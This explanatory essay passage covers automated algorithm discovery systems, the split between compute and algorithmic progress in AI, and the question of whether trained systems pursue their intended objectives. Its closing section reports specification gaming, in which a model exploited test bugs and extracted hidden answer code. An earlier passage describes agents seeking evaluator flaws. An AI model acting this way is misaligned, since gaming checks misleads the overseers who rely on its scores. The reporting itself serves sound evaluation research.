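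Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of Gaspard's six human-made games. The test used small agents that learned for 4 million steps, whereas DiscoRL's discovery process had trained agents for 20 to 200 million. A discovered rule, like a human-designed method, may work best under conditions similar to those in which it was developed.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, introduced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), uses a language model to modify programs rather than changing them at random, which usually breaks them. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person provides instructions for the task, an initial program, and an evaluator that scores code. The system picks earlier programs from a database for the model to modify, then runs the new versions and adds the best correct ones to the database. A fixed selection method, written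 by people, also keeps some programs because they differ from the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

The language model makes sensible programs much more likely to come up early in this search, as a well-chosen programming language does in Levin search. Its suggestions draw on a huge amount of human-written code. AlphaEvolve therefore needs far fewer tries than AutoML-Zero, but only because it starts with much more human knowledge.

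AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications of single numbers to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), 49 had been the best result for general number systems since Strassen.

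Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied repeatedly, to blocks inside blocks. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes six rounds, so the number of multiplications falls by 12%, from 49⁶ (about 13.8 billion) to 48⁶ (about 12.2 billion). For very large matrices, the number grows as the number of rows to the power 2.792 instead of 2.807. Abraham Waksman published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970, but it can't be repeated in this way because it requires *a* × *b* to equal *b* × *a*, which isn't true of blocks.

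AlphaEvolve found the 48-step procedure by improving a program that searches for such procedures, an approach that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls a "meta-search". People wrote the initial program and the evaluator, but no person had managed to find the procedure. The evaluator is easy to trust here because anyone can check the algebra and count the multiplications.

Google has put some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries to work. Google DeepMind reported that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important step in training Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. These figures come from the company itself. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* also lists chip design as a use. Google offered the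 system to some outside customers in December 2025, and an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) says that it became generally available in July 2026.

Gemini generates AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, so Gemini's faster training is a small example of the process Good described, in which an AI system helps build its successor. But a 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by only one day. Anything like an explosion would require many more such savings, or much larger ones.

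Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues say in *AgentDiscover* (2026) that AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on roughly a fifth of more than fifty open problems in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that the evaluator, which scores the answers, is "typically provided by the user", so somebody usually has to work out how to score an answer before the search can begin.

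### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs for other tasks but doesn't change its own search procedure. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine as an agent to edit its own code. "Darwin" refers to its use of trial and selection in place of the Gödel machine's proofs.

The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then went as follows:

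1. The system picks an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, but so are those with few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

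Keeping weaker agents lets the search return to an idea that becomes useful only after a later change. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The changes included better tools for editing files, ways to handle long texts, and a step in which the system reviews its own proposed solutions.

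The full system did better than two variants of it. In one, the original agent made every change, so improvements never fed back into the editing. In the other, each agent built only on the latest version. These results suggest that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at changing itself. The other systems described so far had hardly tested this feedback, which is part of Good's argument.

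The system improved only the code around its language model, and the fixed model may limit how far such edits can go. Some of the gain may also come from test-time compute, since reviewing a solution takes extra operations. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench problems probably appear in the training data of language models, which could have inflated the scores. The score also more than doubled on Polyglot, which is less exposed to that problem.

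People also set fixed rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### Autoresearch loops

In 2026 Karpathy published a much simpler loop for improving the training of a small language model. As *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) describes it, an agent edits the file that contains the training code, runs one training job, and checks the model's loss on text held out from training. It keeps the edit if the loss falls and otherwise restores the old code. People now call loops of this kind "autoresearch".

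In an autoresearch loop, a candidate can change the structure of the network, the optimizer or the schedule of step sizes, all of which people chose for the photograph sorter. AutoML-Zero could change them too, but it used toy programs, while an autoresearch loop edits code that people already use. People supply that code, choose the measure and pay for the computer.

Ji and Ding studied how such loops perform over successive rounds, using public records from AutoSOTA, a similar system that starts from the code behind published research. In the first two rounds, 70% of the changes helped, and those that did improved the score by 3.6% on average. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, with an average gain of 0.3%. Counting changes that didn't help as zero, the average gain per attempt fell by a factor of nearly twenty, from about 2.5% to 0.13%.

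The loops also became worse at choosing what to try. In one test, a language model had to predict which of two proposed changes would work better. When no earlier changes had succeeded, it was right in 82.8% of the cases where it answered consistently. After three or more successes, the figure fell to 56.9%, not much better than chance. Showing the model a few similar past attempts and their outcomes raised its accuracy to 83.5%. Ji and Ding then built a loop that compares several proposals and trains with only the most promising one. Over 4,000 training runs on three kinds of task, it got better results than the ordinary loop for the same number of runs.

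These shrinking gains count against a simple version of the intelligence explosion, in which improvements keep coming at a steady rate. They don't refute Good's argument, in which each designer is better than the last, because the agent proposing the changes is no more capable in the sixth round than in the first. The loops also start with code that experts have already tuned, so the easy improvements may run out unusually early.

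### Agents that plan the search

In AlphaEvolve, people fix the order of the steps and how the search picks old programs to build on. Several systems from 2026 leave some or all of these decisions to a language-model agent. The agent in Qiu, Hu and colleagues' *AlgoEvo* (2026), for example, decides when to read code, diagnose a fault, make an edit or request a score, although a fixed formula still picks the earlier design that guides each step. The researchers used it to design methods for problems such as planning delivery routes. On two routing problems, it beat the strongest rival system by 4 to 7%. Each system could score up to 500 candidates, and AlgoEvo found its best after about 35.

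AgentDiscover, from a team at Texas A&M University, is among the strongest published results of late 2026. Its agent plans the search, runs its own experiments, and records every idea and result in a database. When the agent gets stuck, it ends the session, and a new one starts with a fresh context but the same database. A second agent can read the records of past sessions and write advice for later ones.

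Farahbakhsh and colleagues justify this design with Sutton's bitter lesson, because a search strategy fixed in advance is built-in human knowledge, and with the no-free-lunch theorem, because no strategy is best for every problem. They also cite a comparison of 30 fixed strategies, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems.

On eleven standard tasks in mathematics and computer systems, AgentDiscover matched or improved on the best published result. Its programs would also have placed first in seven past contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site where people compete to write the best approximate solution to a hard problem. The contest results are impressive because the programs were compared with skilled human programmers on problems the researchers didn't invent. But the contests were over, so the language model may have seen strong published solutions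 in training, while the human competitors had to work without them and meet a deadline.

In *EurekAgent*, Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) report a new best answer to the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Their system reached 2.635999, compared with 2.635986 for the previous best AI result and about 2.634 for the best human one. The language-model use cost less than $11. The improvement on the human record is under 0.1%, so the low cost may be more significant than the score.

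All three teams had to protect the evaluator from the agent. Xin and colleagues keep the scoring program where the agent can't read or change it. Qiu and colleagues discard any run in which the agent scores a candidate without counting it against the budget. Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected several evaluators from earlier research whose flaws let a program score well without solving the problem. AutoML-Zero's random changes might also have found such a flaw by chance, but a capable agent can search for one deliberately.

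### What people still supply

The table shows who supplied each part of the search. The autoresearch row describes the kind of loop that Ji and Ding tested.

| System | Search space | Starting program | Evaluator | Compute budget | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | People: three functions built from 65 operations | None: the programs began empty | People: accuracy on small picture tasks | People: up to 10,000 processes | People: five days |
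| DiscoRL | People: the settings of one meta-network | Random parameters in a network that people designed | People: rewards in up to 103 games | People: 2,048 processor cores for Disco103 | People: the run took 60 hours |
| AlphaEvolve | The user, through the task and the code open to change | The user, with a language model to propose changes | The user, in most cases | The user | The user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | People: the agent's own code, but not its language model | People: a simple agent with two tools | People: two sets of programming tasks | People | People: 80 rounds |
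| Autoresearch loops | People: the training code | People: working training code | People: loss or accuracy after training | People: a number of training runs | People: the end of the budget |
| AgentDiscover | People: any program that fits the task | People: a task description and a coding agent | People: a fixed scoring program | People: a number of candidates | People set the limit; the agent ends its own sessions |

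People now restrict the search space much less. AutoML-Zero couldn't express a convolution, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can write anything in Python, a general-purpose programming language. People also have much less control over the search process. They wrote AutoML-Zero's rules for both changing and selecting programs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model makes the changes. AgentDiscover's agent makes the changes and also chooses which earlier attempts to build on.

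The later systems start with more human work. AutoML-Zero began with empty programs and DiscoRL with random numbers, while the later systems begin with a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code, and usually with a working program as well. This is much of the reason they can find something useful in dozens or hundreds of tries instead of trillions. Someone who thinks humans still design the algorithms could fairly say that people's past designs deserve some of the credit. But human designers also learn from earlier designers, and Strassen still gets the credit for his method.

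Humans kept control of the evaluator, the compute budget and the overall stopping rule in every row. Agents have gained a little freedom within those limits, such as deciding when to start a new session. Researchers have begun to build systems that change their own evaluator, but none of these six does.

These results show that the design claim is not true of every algorithm, since no person designed DiscoRL's learning rule or the 48-step matrix method. The automation claim still mostly holds, because people set up each search and specified its goal. But this can take much less work than designing the algorithm by hand. For example, AtCoder's staff had already written the contest problems and scoring rules for human competitors, and AgentDiscover could use them to produce winning programs without anyone at Texas A&M needing to know how to solve the problems.

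The systems have succeeded most clearly where a computer can score a candidate quickly and with little computation. An evaluator can check a matrix method almost instantly, and a small training run finishes soon enough to test hundreds of changes. Testing a change to a frontier language model may require far more computation, so even an excellent automated designer could spend most of its time waiting for compute.

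## How much of AI's progress came from computation and how much from algorithms

### Chess engines on old and new machines

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 a second and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess engines, which examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match.

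AlphaZero looked at a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did far more computation on each. Stockfish scored a position with a short formula written by people, while AlphaZero used a large neural network. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, which gave it roughly 2,000 processor cycles per position. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, which could do up to about six billion simple operations per position. AlphaZero's hardware could therefore do more arithmetic per second.

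AlphaZero also did most of its computing before the match. It learned by playing 44 million games against itself, using 5,000 specialised chips for about nine hours. At their peak rate, the chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10²² operations in that time, though real programs rarely reach the peak. The four chips it used in the match would have needed about fifteen months to generate the same games.

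Running a modern chess engine on an old machine is a better way to separate the effect of algorithms from that of hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke reduced the computing power available to Stockfish 8. He later wrote in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* that the engine's rating was 3,400 under tournament conditions and still about 3,000 with the power of a 1997 desktop computer. He estimated that it would play at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz processor from 1994, which implies that the right program could have beaten Kasparov without a supercomputer. Hippke estimated that the better algorithms were equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

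In the same test, faster hardware also helped, adding 400 rating points to the same program on the newer machine. Modern computers also helped improve the program itself, because Stockfish's developers test each proposed change in thousands of games on volunteers' machines, which nobody could have done on that scale in 1994. Hippke also found that slow hardware hurts engines based on neural networks more than conventional ones.

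Over several decades, computation and algorithms seem to have contributed similar amounts to progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. For chess and Go, she estimated how much each doubling of hardware improved performance and credited the rest of the improvement to software. She considered her figures optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast.

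### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers apply the same subtraction to language models. Economists do something similar when they attribute to productivity whatever growth they can't explain by extra labour and capital, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. The usual model is

C = A × T

where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and C is capability, on a scale chosen so that it rises in proportion to compute if the algorithms stay the same. Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers calculate it as C / T.

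*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from the research institute Epoch AI, describes two ways to estimate how fast algorithms improve. One is to track the size of the smallest training run that has reached a given level of ability. If that size falls from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ in a year, algorithms have improved tenfold. The other is to fit a formula that relates compute, date and performance across many models.

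*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied such a formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by about a factor of three each year, or by half every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of abilities. It combined many benchmarks into a single scale, because most become too easy within a few years. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) followed the smallest training runs between 2023 and 2025. Scher wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI.

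| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, median over levels of ability | 16 times | |
| Scher, weighted average over levels | about 60 times | |
| Scher, overall guess for the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

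These ranges are too wide to settle whether computation or algorithms contributed more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and hardware and spending account for 59% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve tenfold, the share from hardware and spending falls to 41%.

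The data are sparse because companies often keep their training compute secret. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling at that rate, it would fall about 240 million-fold in a year. Scher's estimates range from about twofold a year at one level of ability to 30,000-fold at another. Estimates based on formulas have a different weakness, because they usually assume that every company has equally good algorithms on a given date. The Epoch AI article offers a guess of about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, but acknowledges that the guess might change from day to day.

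Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher estimates catch-up, or how quickly developers become able to reproduce an existing ability with less compute. They can often do this by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model with about 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from compute that others had already used to train larger models.

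Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, the improvement between them would be about a million-fold, yet their designs are fairly similar. According to the Epoch AI article, much of the difference probably came from training text, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on this. The role of data supports Brooks's complaint that accounts of AI progress overlook the human work on data, though models now do some of that work.

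### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute individual algorithmic improvements save. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older equivalents and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together reduced it by less than a factor of ten, well short of the product of the individual savings.

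They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language systems used before 2017, at several sizes. To reach an easy target loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder target, it needed 29 times as much.

The gap widened because the two designs follow different scaling laws. Suppose the loss above the floor is a × C^(−α) for the older design and b × C^(−β) for the newer one, where C is compute. If α and β are equal, the newer design reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same factor at every scale. If β is larger, that factor grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β), where C is the compute the older design would need. A larger compute budget then increases the newer design's advantage even if neither design changes.

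Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the amount of computation used in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, they credit the move from LSTMs to transformers with a 352-fold gain in efficiency and the Chinchilla balance between model size and text with another 3.7-fold. The remaining improvements multiply this by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The 2024 formula implied a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would give.

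The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline design. Suppose a company trains the same modern design every year and raises its compute budget at the historical rate. Its algorithmic advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a standard transformer stays at a factor of two. Because the company's design never changes, the 63% growth comes entirely from the added compute.

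*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this dependence as a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both rise from 10 to 100.

| Order of the changes | Start | After the first change | After both | Credit to algorithms | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then algorithms | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
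| Algorithms, then compute | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | None | 100-fold |

The starting and finishing points are the same in both orders, but algorithms get half the credit in one and none in the other. Neither answer is more correct, because much of the gain exists only when both changes are present. Real systems are less extreme than this formula, but the split of credit still depends on the order for any design that works better at larger scale.

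The transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, but researchers still disagree about how strong this effect is, and the size of the advantage at the frontier is much less certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested for changes in the scaling exponents and judged them negligible, because adding them to the formula hardly improved its fit to existing models. Gundlach and colleagues trained models directly, but their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure relies on extending the curves across some five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* estimates the transformer's advantage at large scale to be 10- to 50-fold.

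Compute may also have influenced which algorithms researchers developed. They may have concentrated on designs that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If budgets had stopped growing in 2012, researchers might have found better methods for small computers.

### More tries with the same model

People can also give a finished model more test-time compute, and the simplest way is to let it try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

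1 − (1 − p)^k

At *p* = 1%, ten tries give a 10% chance, a hundred give 63%, and about 300 give 95%. If *p* is zero, the chance is zero for any number of tries.

When a model has a small chance *p* of solving a problem in one try, giving it a hundred times as many tries helps about as much as changing the model to raise *p* a hundredfold. In this range, faster hardware can replace better design. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, only a different model or method helps.

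The formula also assumes a reliable checker. If a model gives a hundred answers and one is right, the problem is solved only if someone can tell which one. Taking the most common answer works when the model is usually right, but at *p* = 1% the most common answer is probably wrong.

An average success rate may not show whether a model has a small chance of solving each problem or no chance of solving most of them. In January 2026 The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a database of AI attempts at the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between 1 and 2% of the attempts had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. If every problem had a 2% chance of being solved per try, a hundred tries at each would solve about 87% of them. If the model could always solve 2% of the problems and never the rest, a hundred tries at each would still solve only 2%.

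### Why written steps help

A model can also use extra compute on a single longer attempt. Problems with long chains of dependent steps, like the hard Sudoku puzzle described earlier, require a longer attempt.

Suppose a model is given a list of swaps among five cups, such as "swap cups 1 and 3", and must output where each cup ends up. A transformer with 100 layers processes the list in 100 steps, however long the list is. Each layer can examine the whole list but can use only what the layers below have computed. Theorists believe but haven't proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do this correctly for lists of every length. They expect this difficulty only with five or more cups.

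If the model writes down the arrangement after every swap, each new line depends only on the line before it and one more swap. The network also runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the text. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps (one that grows as a fixed power of the input's length), provided the transformer may also write a polynomial number of steps. Their proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

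The cup problem doesn't strictly require a long chain of steps, because two swaps combine into a single rearrangement. With enough processors, a machine could combine 1,024 swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Repeated squaring seems to have no such shortcut. Starting from 2, repeatedly squaring the number and keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 gives 4, 16, 25 and 9, and each result depends on the one before.

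In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion such squarings, using a number much larger than 77. Anyone who knew that number's factors could take a shortcut, but Rivest kept them secret and expected the puzzle to last 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. A rival team with a circuit that squared numbers faster expected to need only two months. A thousand extra processors would hardly have helped either of them, so speed in the strict sense can decide whether anyone solves a problem like this by a deadline.

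Developers had to change how they train models before long written attempts at a problem became useful. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. These models also cost substantially more to run. The improvement, too, depended on both algorithms and computation, since a better training method made it worthwhile to use more compute when answering.

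### Open mathematics problems on a budget

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, compared current models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures and judged that a resolution of any of them could be published in a high-level journal. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The formula for repeated tries requires a reliable checker, which Lean provides.

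Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra's two successes in 68, against zero, could be luck, but further runs make that less likely. Across all attempts, Astra disproved one of the two conjectures six times out of six and proved the other four times out of four. Another model about as reliable on them would almost certainly have resolved at least one in its single attempts. Astra also didn't succeed by using more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tokens cost about twice as much, and its two successes cost $218 and $247, so each took fewer tokens than $300 would buy from Sol. But the comparison doesn't control for training compute, so Astra's advantage may come from a better design, better data or a larger training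 run.

A pricing error gave Astra a larger budget, and with it Astra disproved a third conjecture. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software charged for its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran on to between $545 and $572. The third disproof cost $405, and the testers left it out of the official score.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that they then ran more attempts with larger budgets and various settings. The table includes the original run.

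| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Spending about eleven times as much raised the number of resolved conjectures from two to five, though some of the money went on resolving the same conjectures again.

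Astra's 172 failures on the other 56 fit a chance of zero best, but they don't rule out a chance of about 1% per attempt. If each attempt had a 1% chance, 172 failures in a row would happen 18% of the time, compared with about once in 7,000 times if the chance were 5%. At 1%, a hundred attempts would probably resolve a given conjecture for about $30,000.

Many short attempts would not have worked as well as a few long ones. Every success took at least five hours and cost at least $47, and the longest took 84 hours. If the testers had split each $300 budget into sixty $5 attempts, Astra would probably have resolved nothing.

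By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of the solutions. Many came from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of results from an internal model. Both the model and the budget differed from those in Epoch AI's runs, so we can't tell from these solutions whether the model or the budget made the difference.

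A new model's success is evidence of greater ability only if older models fail under the same conditions. Otherwise, it may come from more searching, better prompts or an unusually easy problem. The essay *But Dumbo could already fly?* raised this problem after an earlier OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A mathematician got a model that was already on sale to reproduce that result.

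### One model with two kinds of memory

The results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, come closer to a controlled comparison. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports scores for the same model in two harnesses, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game.

In the Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

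| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

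The Provider Adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost in every row. Astra scored higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The model was the same and cost less to run, so the improvement came from a change to the human-designed software around it and can't be explained by faster hardware.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar test with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. In the official harness, the model lost its earlier reasoning after every move and had to work the game out again. When the harness kept that reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same pattern.

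Even in the Standard harness, where memory was poor, raising effort from low to maximum increased Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7%, while the total cost fell. A model that thinks longer about each move may waste fewer moves, so the money spent is only a rough guide to how much useful computation took place.

People wrote the memory features, but those features would not have made a weak model good at the games. Astra also needed the abilities it gained in training, which took a lot of compute. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies and the Provider Adapter to see what each model can do with its maker's tools.

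### An experiment that would separate speed from design

Researchers could isolate the effect of speed by running one trained model on machines that differ only in how long each step takes. The software and random choices would stay the same, and every answer would have a deadline. The differences in score would show how much speed helps that particular design.

Measuring the effect of design as well would require testing old and new designs with different amounts of compute. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a 2021 proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, suggests running the program that won the 1995 computer championship and a recent version of Stockfish on both old and new hardware. Suppose the new engine could beat the old one with 1% of the old hardware, but the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware to compete with the new one.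 The new methods would then help as much as 100 times more compute on the old hardware and 10,000 times more on the new. If the two factors were equal, the benefit of better methods wouldn't depend on the hardware.

Researchers could take language model designs from several years and train each on the same text with several amounts of compute. They would then test every model on new problems, again with several amounts of compute. Some tests should fix the total number of operations but vary how many run in sequence, for instance by comparing one long attempt with many short ones.

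If the old designs stopped improving well below the level of the new ones, the speed claim would be right about those designs. If they kept improving and eventually caught up, compute could replace the missing ideas, and the experiment would show how much compute that takes. If the gap kept widening as compute increased, that would confirm that the contributions of compute and algorithms can't be separated.

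The most useful missing result is how well an LSTM performs when trained with a budget from 2023 or later. The largest LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had about 20 million parameters. Cost is one obstacle, and tuning is another. Researchers took years to learn how to train large transformers well, and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs. A huge LSTM might therefore do badly because of poor settings, but engineers who spent years improving those settings would no longer be testing the old design. Researchers would have to decide in advance how much tuning to allow each design.

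## Whether trained systems pursue the objectives humans specified

More compute and better algorithms both make a system better at whatever its training rewards. Experiments give reasons to doubt that the reward is what people wanted and that the finished system pursues it, though people who say that humans set AI's goals often assume both.

### Four meanings of "goal"

When an internet provider trains an assistant to handle complaints by text, for example, "goal" can refer to what people want, the objective they write down, what training rewards, or what the finished system tends to pursue.

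| Meaning | In the example | How it can differ from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | Customers' problems get solved | |
| The written objective | Each complaint closes and stays closed for a week | A customer who gives up also stays away |
| What training rewards | A second model reads the conversation and predicts whether the complaint will stay closed | The second model gives high scores to friendly endings, even if the customer comes back the next day |
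| What the finished system tends to pursue | Getting customers to restart their routers | Restarting solved nearly every problem in training, so the assistant suggests it for billing errors too, which even the second model would score badly |

The provider uses the second model because waiting a week to score each answer would make training too slow. Every choice in the table is reasonable, but together they produce an assistant that answers billing questions with advice about routers, a behavior nobody asked for.

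*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) criticises the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. It divides the shortfall into three errors. Suppose the best possible loss on a task is 0.10, but the best this particular network could reach is 0.12, an error of 0.02. The parameters that best fit the training examples give a loss of 0.17 on real cases, because the examples aren't fully representative, which adds an error of 0.05. Training stops slightly short of those parameters, at a loss of 0.18, which adds another 0.01. The belief is true only if all three errors are zero, which doesn't happen in practice.

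The argument is sound, but a system can make errors without pursuing a different goal, as the photograph sorter described earlier does when it mislabels some frogs. To show that a system pursues a different goal, researchers need to find that its failures consistently lead towards some other result.

### Specification gaming

In specification gaming, a system scores well in a way that the people who set the objective did not intend. The assistant would be doing this if it learned to coax a "thank you" out of customers whose connection still didn't work.

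In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

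The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest may understate the model's skill, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. The highest gives a model the same credit for finding the answer to a long task as for doing weeks of engineering.

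An evaluation doesn't change the model's parameters, so GPT-5.6 Sol gained no training reward by cheating and presumably acquired the tendency during training. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback may reward the appearance of correctness instead of a finished task, which could produce this tendency. But METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model.

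Developers can score each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where each step is easy to check. That evidence doesn't show that the method would catch an agent that takes sensible steps towards the wrong objective.

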